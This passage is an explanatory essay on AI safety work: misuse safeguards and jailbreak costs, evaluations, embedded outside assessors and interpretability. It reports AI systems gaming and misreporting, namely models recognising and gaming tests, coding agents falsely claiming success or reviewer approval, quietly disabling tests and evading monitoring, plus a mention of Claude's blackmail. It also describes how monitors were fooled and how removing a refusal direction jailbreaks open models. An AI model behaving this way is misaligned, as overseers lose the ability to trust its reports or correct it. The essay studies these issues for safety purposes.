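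Monitoring means looking for patterns across conversations so that staff can ban a user or repair a filter. Anthropic says it could look more closely at people who repeatedly set off its classifiers. The 339 participants in the public challenge averaged nearly 900 interactions each, which would have given the company plenty of material to examine. The drawbacks are that a warning may come after the help has been given, innocent customers can fall under suspicion, and company staff have to read private conversations.

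The benefit of both layers is harder to measure than that of a filter, because it depends on how persistent attackers are and how easily someone who has lost an account can get another.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

Determined experts can usually defeat a model's safeguards eventually, so outside testers tend to measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards on requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than 7 hours for the second model and had to develop their own method.

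A fortyfold increase in half a year is real progress, but it was measured on one pair of models and one type of request, and both models were jailbroken. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Seven hours is a day's work for an expert, although the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Once someone finds a jailbreak, they can share it with others, so much depends on how fast the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability.

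Progress has been much slower outside biology and at some companies. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how hard models are to break, and it thinks the amount of work a company puts into its defences matters most.

Safeguards still differed greatly between companies in July 2026, when the non-profit FAR.AI compared four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It used an automated toolkit to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Across every field tested, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nothing the testers tried worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above an estimated $14,000.

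FAR.AI presents these figures as a floor and warns that a skilled attacker would find more. A cost of $14,000 would also not deter a group seriously planning mass murder. But the worst result matters more than the best one, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. If anybody can break one capable model for $58, then *s*, the share of refused people who get equivalent help elsewhere, stays high for all the other models.

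### Open weights remove most of the layers

Most of these barriers assume that the developer runs the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, the developer can't check their account or monitor what they do. The filters are separate programs, which the user can leave out. Trained refusals come with the download, but the UK AI Security Institute says people can remove them cheaply with basic techniques. The developer also can't repair or recall copies that have already been downloaded.

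Filtering the training data is the only safeguard that stays with a model wherever it is used, which was the main reason for the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. After training, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, and found them substantially resistant to up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these also failed quickly when the team retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia text, whereas this retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

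Filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, and they did well on the same sort of question when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. The defence that had worn off under retraining helped here, so it complements filtering, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model gives less extra help to a person who can look the information up. That is partly right, but a novice who has the right paper may still need it explained, and a model can do that.

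The team also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to make relearning even harder. The training gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

Strong safeguards on the best closed models can still delay misuse until open models catch up. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that catching up takes four to eight months. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for attacks that will later become easy.

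### The attacks of autumn 2026

The results above come from tests. FAR.AI notes that people have already used models to help plan actual terrorist attacks and design explosive devices, but records of such misuse don't include the attacks that safeguards prevented.

The largest recent change in real harm has been in hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks carried out with AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software meant for authorised security testing, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to commercial models without the developer's permission.

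The marked rise is reported without a count, and its timing is a little puzzling. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both reports can be true, because attackers may use AI more often without breaking in more often, and victims' reports take time to arrive.

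The rise doesn't prove that safeguards fail. Attackers who used open models never faced a commercial developer's safeguards. Resold access reflects worse on the developers, because a reseller's customers have got around the account checks. But those customers may still have faced the filters, and the agency's warning doesn't show how well the filters worked.

Another possible reading is that good safeguards on commercial models pushed criminals towards unguarded ones. The reported warning doesn't establish that attackers tried a guarded model, were refused and then switched. The word "cheap" suggests a simpler explanation: criminals may have picked open models because they cost almost nothing, in which case they would have picked them even if commercial models had no safeguards.

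The rise shows that attackers have routes the best safeguards don't cover, but it doesn't show that the safeguards failed or that they diverted attackers to other models. Developers could provide better evidence because they know which accounts they have banned and when they tightened each filter. If attacks through one company's models dropped after such a change, and attacks through other models did not rise by as much, that would be evidence that the change reduced attacks overall.

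Safeguards may have kept these attacks from being worse. According to Martin, the agency said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no new capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by contrast, two of the strongest closed models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test and says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. If those safeguards hold up in public use, they are keeping considerable skill away from ordinary criminals, at least until open models catch up.

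### How much a novice gains

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the model's help would have added. If a would-be attacker would fail even with a fully cooperative model, or would succeed without one, the filter makes no difference. The earlier example of a filter that halves a test score can be extended to include this:

harm prevented = *N* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

*N* is the number of people who ask for harmful help. As before, *d* is the drop in how often the model helps, and *s* is the share of refused people who find help elsewhere. The chance that a person goes on to do harm is *p*₁ with the help and *p*₀ without it. The earlier example set *p*₁ to 10% and implicitly set *p*₀ to zero, so the filter prevented two harmful acts. If half of those who did harm would have done it without AI, *p*₀ would be 5% and the filter would prevent one.

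Jailbreak tests measure only *d*. For the last factor, the UK AI Security Institute compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. Both groups were asked to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

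How much an odds ratio of 4.7 raises the success rate depends on the rate in the internet group. If 20% of that group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 54%, compared with about 9% if only 2% had. The ratio measures the model's effect only if people were randomly assigned to the groups. If they chose for themselves, the more motivated people may have picked the model.

Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out. A novice has to keep cultures alive, notice contamination and work out why a step failed. The institute says its internal studies found that novices given a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This is worrying, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Careful, motivated people probably ask more questions and do better laboratory work, so some correlation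 between consulting the model and succeeding would appear even if its advice were useless.

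## Testing models before and after release

The experiments with novices are a kind of evaluation, and an evaluation lowers risk only if someone acts differently because of the result.

### From a score to a decision

A developer worried about biological weapons might start with a specific threat, such as an amateur trying to grow a dangerous virus. Its testers can't have volunteers do that, so they score how much the model helps volunteers with a harmless task that needs some of the same knowledge. The developer then compares the score with a threshold, ideally one it set before seeing the results. A score above the threshold should lead to action, such as a stronger filter or a delayed release.

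Any of these steps can fail. The task may leave out the hardest part of the crime, or the threshold may be so vague that almost any score passes. A company can also release a model despite a clear sign of danger. Developers do sometimes act on unclear results, though, as they did when they added protections against biological misuse in 2025.

Failures did change a decision at OpenAI. The company reports that after incidents with a new model built for long tasks, it paused the model's internal use, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the failures into new tests. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Developers rarely report whether better scores carry over to real use, so the finding is valuable, although OpenAI was judging its own work.

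Outside testers have prompted fixes too. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions in passing. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

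In another case, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway because of its small sample and coarse questions. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion of very low risk if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the text. Nobody has shown that either fix prevented harm, but in both cases outsiders found something that the company had missed or misreported.

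### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures the most a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform, while a tendency test measures how it behaves when nobody is pushing it towards the bad behaviour. Capability matters most for misuse, because attackers will try hard to get what they want from the model. For loss of control, testers need to know both. In December 2024, Apollo Research found that several frontier models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal (*Scheming research*). This established a capability, but it is a poor guide to how often the models would scheme in ordinary work.

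The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

*P*(success) = σ(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *a* and *b* are numbers that METR fits to the data, and σ again turns the result into a probability. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solved 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its horizon would be four hours, meaning that it would solve half of the tasks that take a person four hours, however long the model itself took.

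The measure gives evaluators one scale for models of very different ability. METR (2026) has estimated horizons for a series of Claude models and used the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 when reviewing that model's risk report. OpenAI included METR's measure in the outside testing of GPT-5. However, the measure mainly covers software work with a clear right answer, and it stops being informative once a model can do nearly all the tasks. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have the same problem and no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

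As with red-teaming, a capability test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is harmless. The testers may, for instance, have lacked tools that someone later connects to the model. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test would reveal the ability half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85). A test that would reveal it 90% of the time would lower the chance to about 4%, but for an ability that no model has yet shown, testers can only guess how often their test would reveal it.

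Tendency tests also have trouble detecting rare behaviour. After *n* independent runs without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A model that never misbehaved in 3,000 runs might therefore still misbehave once in every 1,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that would be 1,000 incidents daily, even if the tests resembled real use perfectly.

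Scores can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, the model worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. This was impressive, but the test was meant to measure how well the model could find obscure information on the web.

### Testing only the finished model is too late

Developers have let outsiders test models before release for several years. OpenAI says it has done so since GPT-4. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said it had given outside testers both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

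Early access matters because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used only by the company's staff could also sabotage its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and no test of the model can reveal those.

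Risk reports are meant to cover the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for product launches. The developers had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

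Anthropic publishes its own risk reports. In its 186-page report from August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier meant to stop help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. Good results in bounty programmes are little use if the classifier isn't fully switched on. Publishing a mistake like this is useful because outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

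### When models recognise the test

A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, sometimes writes this in its reasoning, but sometimes the only sign is in its internal activity. This awareness would do no harm if models behaved the same whether or not they thought they were being tested, a property Cheema calls evaluation invariance.

In Anthropic's latest published results, an investigator could connect Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, continuing a rise from earlier models. The investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores the strength of the evidence from 1 to 10. The 43% covers transcripts that scored 6 or more, and excludes those where the model noticed the test and carried on as before. As cheema points out, Anthropic has not reported how large the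 effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

Other developers see the same trend. According to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), OpenAI said in early December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

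A simple formula shows why this damages test results:

measured rate = *a* × *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *m*₂

Here *a* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *m*₁ is how often it misbehaves when it suspects one, and *m*₂ is how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose *m*₁ is 1% and *m*₂ is 10%. If the model suspects a test in 40% of runs, the measured rate of misbehavior is 6.4%. If a later version suspects one in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls by 70%, to 1.9%, even though the model treats real users exactly as before. Anthropic's 43% is roughly an estimate of *a*, but correcting the score also requires *m*₁ and *m*₂.

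There is some direct evidence of such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, into an environment that tempts it to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also had an almost perfect record in most of peralice's other environments, yet it cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop is large.

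Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for models that often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. For example, a model that thinks it is in a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in a customer's system. Similarly, in Anthropic's simulated attack, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the targets were simulated.

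The findings of Hsu and Arnesen and of peralice both fit the idea that models respond to what they think the tester wants. Hsu and Arnesen found that simply telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but that telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially and telling it a false one worsened them. The line that peralice added did make a difference, but it told the model that the test measured behaviour as well as that it was being tested.

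A third experiment supports this. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a late version of o3 on invented documents. One copy was taught that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks, and the other was taught the reverse. The researchers taught this through training because a statement in the prompt might have alerted the model. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy taught that the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other did so 9% of the time, so both mostly did what they had been taught the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders valued.

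### Attempts to make tests more realistic

Models can recognize a test when tools return implausible data, so developers try to make simulated systems respond as real ones would. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI also uses real prompts. It removes identifying details from recent user conversations, keeps the opening of each one and has the unreleased model continue from there. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and the results should reflect what customers ask for. The method works best for common problems, because replaying recent conversations won't show how the new model would respond to a request that none of them contain, such as help planning a massacre.

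Outsiders can't easily copy this approach because most of the conversations it requires are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the companies hold the most informative evidence about how their models behave.

Another remedy is to change the model's internal activity so that it stops recognising the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, discusses an experiment that tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising the tests. However, suppressing these features may also have made the model less suspicious in general, and it might have misbehaved for that reason.

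Researchers can also study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Because these situations weren't staged, they are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than simulations are, but this method can find a problem only after it has happened.

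Companies therefore also run monitors that watch agents as they work. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past its monitors. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, because models write down their reasoning. That protection would disappear if models learned to plan without writing down their reasoning, or to disguise what they wrote.

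According to AIAIAI.FYI, the UK AI Security Institute has warned British policymakers that monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves.

### Who does the testing, and on what terms

Until recently, most outside testers worked from whatever a company chose to send them. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

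By then, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. It compared the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

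OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. Access is narrower than at Anthropic because each assessor works within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as an essential condition. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

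| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Veto, or removal of any part |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public |
| The terms that Anthropic announced in October | About as much as its own risk staff | Redaction in narrow categories |
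| OpenAI's pilots | What each agreed scope allows | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks the assessors are well chosen and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. A narrow scope isn't always a weakness, since Transluce may well learn more about one set of tests in six weeks than a general inspector would. But a company that sets the scope can keep assessors away from its worst problem, perhaps without knowing the problem exists.

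### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October shows what closer access can reveal. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. It expressed more uncertainty in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

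The tiny difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because companies attach precautions to thresholds, though either wording might be technically correct. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known that the company itself was unsure.

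METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work had begun before the narrower October terms, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that removing the evidence made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to speed up. This concern is reasonable because a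 safety report that helped rivals move faster could increase the risk. But without the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment on a question where Anthropic has a strong interest in the answer.

Even this access had limits. METR studied records and interviewed staff, but it did not ask for or get the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

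## Looking inside models

METR thought models would struggle to get past Anthropic's monitors because the models write their plans down. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is doing without relying on its words. They study its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text on the way to an answer. Anyone who has the model's parameters can read every activation, but working out what the activations mean is hard because they came out of training and no programmer assigned them a meaning.

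### One feature that spoils a quiz

A small experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, illustrates the usual procedure. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

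The team then looked for the cause inside the model. A mechanism called attention controls how much each earlier piece of text influences what the model writes next. The team found some internal patterns, called features, that detected harm and one linked to refusing. Together, these features reduced the model's attention to the correct option. To test whether this explained the wrong answers, the team turned down only the refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%.

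This last step, changing the feature, showed that it helped cause the model's wrong answers. Without it, the team would have known only that the feature was active when the model gave those answers. The model still got about nine questions wrong, so the feature doesn't fully explain the errors, and the team describes the work as preliminary.

Attackers can use the same kind of knowledge. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions the finding that refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's activations, which implies that removing the direction jailbreaks the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try this.

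### Splitting activity into readable parts

Finding features one at a time is slow, and researchers have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's activity into many more readable parts without anyone naming the parts in advance. It is a small network that takes in a list of activations *a*, describes it using a few features from a very large set, and rebuilds an approximate copy *â* from that description. In a common version, training minimises

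‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features)

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "question mark".

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare these labels with, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their copies of the data accounted for about 71% of its variation. An autoencoder can evidently copy data fairly well without finding most of its true features.

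### The search for a planted goal

In a 2025 experiment, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks and his colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. This is a good test because it has a right answer. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal as one of the things sparse autoencoders have been useful for.

Marks later said the result was less impressive than it first looked, because semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had turned out to be a good alternative. He took this mainly as a sign that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised, and that interpretability as a whole matters less.

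A planted goal is probably easier to find than one that develops by accident. Searchers know there is something to find, and they can look for the training material that was written to plant it. A natural goal may have no such source. For example, Kutasov and colleagues came to think that Claude's blackmail resulted mainly from a gap in its alignment training, and a search of the training data can't turn up missing material. A natural goal might also be spread over many weak habits that don't match any single feature.

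### A simpler method did better

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models, even when the user disguised it with a jailbreak. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, including jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. The researchers also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

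The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the new jailbreaks, because a detector that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They compared this detector with a linear probe, the same kind of simple formula that Anthropic uses as the first stage of its misuse filter.

The probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fit those and handled new requests of a familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

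Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's copy of the activations lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on that copy, the probe's score barely changed on familiar requests but fell by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two groups tracked question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the dataset, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoder. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well.

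Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have done worse in this comparison, since a detector limited to a few concepts won't necessarily cope better with new jailbreaks. He has a point, and Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups' failures on similar tasks and the difficulty of finding cases where the tool clearly did better also influenced them. They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but to keep using them to explore puzzling behaviour.

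Marks also argues that a linear probe used only to sort requests shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody has to understand what it detects. An accurate misuse filter that takes little compute is one of the most useful results of working with activations, but by that standard it isn't evidence that understanding models is useful.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change. It had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, but was disappointed by the progress. Autoencoders' errors showed no sign of going away. Models can also compensate when a researcher disables a component, which hides what the component did. And modern agents reason at length and use tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single answer.

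The team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Each project starts with a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it. The team tries the simplest method first, which may just be reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complex methods only if simple ones fail. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of the team, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

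Some researchers still hope to understand whole networks. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in the open model Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. This is still a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, researchers may have spent years building tools to untangle something that was not very tangled, and whole networks could be much easier to understand than they assumed.

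### Correcting a perfect score

The team's main example of the pragmatic approach is the experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at recognising tests. Anthropic ran it as part of an audit before the model's release in 2025, when the measured rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, a direction in the activations that stands for a concept. A researcher can get one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

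*v* = *a*(looks like a test) − *a*(looks real)

The researcher then subtracts a multiple of *v* from the activations while the model runs, which weakens its internal representation of being tested. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have spent years developing, did no better.

The experiment may have had side effects, so the 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate in real use. But the researchers showed before release that the perfect score was misleading, and they did so without fully understanding the model. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, but the experiment gave it better evidence on which to base that decision.

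In 2026, Anthropic applied the same approach to its newer models, using their internal activity to estimate how often awareness of being tested influenced their choices. Lindsey's team also helped investigate that year's attacks on real systems. Such investigations can guide later training, but they begin only after the harm has happened.

### What else those researchers could have done

Wiblin writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The strongest objection to this growth is that the same people could have reduced risk more by doing something else. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six members, so 300 researchers could staff fifty such teams. On this view, the focus on interpretability may have done AI safety more harm than good.

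Doubts about the field's usefulness date back to at least 2023. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from that year, one participant said the work was very far from being useful and explained little of what went on inside models in key cases. The participant added that it is hard to be confident a new field won't work.

Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other important safety problems. That strengthens the objection, because these researchers could have worked on those problems instead. But they can still switch, as some of the DeepMind team have, so the investment isn't all lost. Other researchers may have joined out of scientific interest and would never have worked on safety otherwise.

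The objection is convincing for sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them and concluded that they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. For interpretability as a whole, whether the objection holds depends on what the alternative work would have achieved, which nobody can measure. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reasonably argues that even people who would rather wait and see should want someone to pursue interpretability now.

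### A check that does not rely on the model's word

Supporters reply that interpretability may be the only check that does not depend on what a model says or does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. His company has a commercial interest in people believing this, but readers can judge the argument for interpretability without trusting him.

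Recent models have made it more urgent. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team used to aim mainly to understand models fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly.

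Monitors that read a model's activations could become much more useful if models write down less of their reasoning. Suppose a monitor that reads the written reasoning misses 10% of bad plans, and a cruder one that reads activations misses 30%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 3%, so the second monitor catches an extra 7 plans in every 100. If later models write down so little that the first monitor misses 80%, the two together miss 24%, and the second monitor catches an extra 56. Interpretability could therefore be a good investment now even if it was a poor one in 2024. In practice, the failures may not be independent, because an unusual plan might well get past both monitors.

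Better tools for reading the reasoning that models don't write down are starting to appear. For instance, to name the currency of the country where Mozart was born, a model might first work out "Austria" without writing it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is meant to identify such intermediate concepts from how small changes in the activations affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy measurements and finds these concepts more reliably.

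Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where a model's behaviour doesn't show whether its reasons are good or bad. For example, a model that tells people what it believes will give the same answers as one that tells them what they already believe, whenever those people are right. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a simpler case, a program that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without using examples labelled by gender. The result became less impressive when a cruder method, deleting gendered words from the text, later turned out to work well too. Marks still thinks interpretability could solve harder versions of the problem that almost nothing else could.

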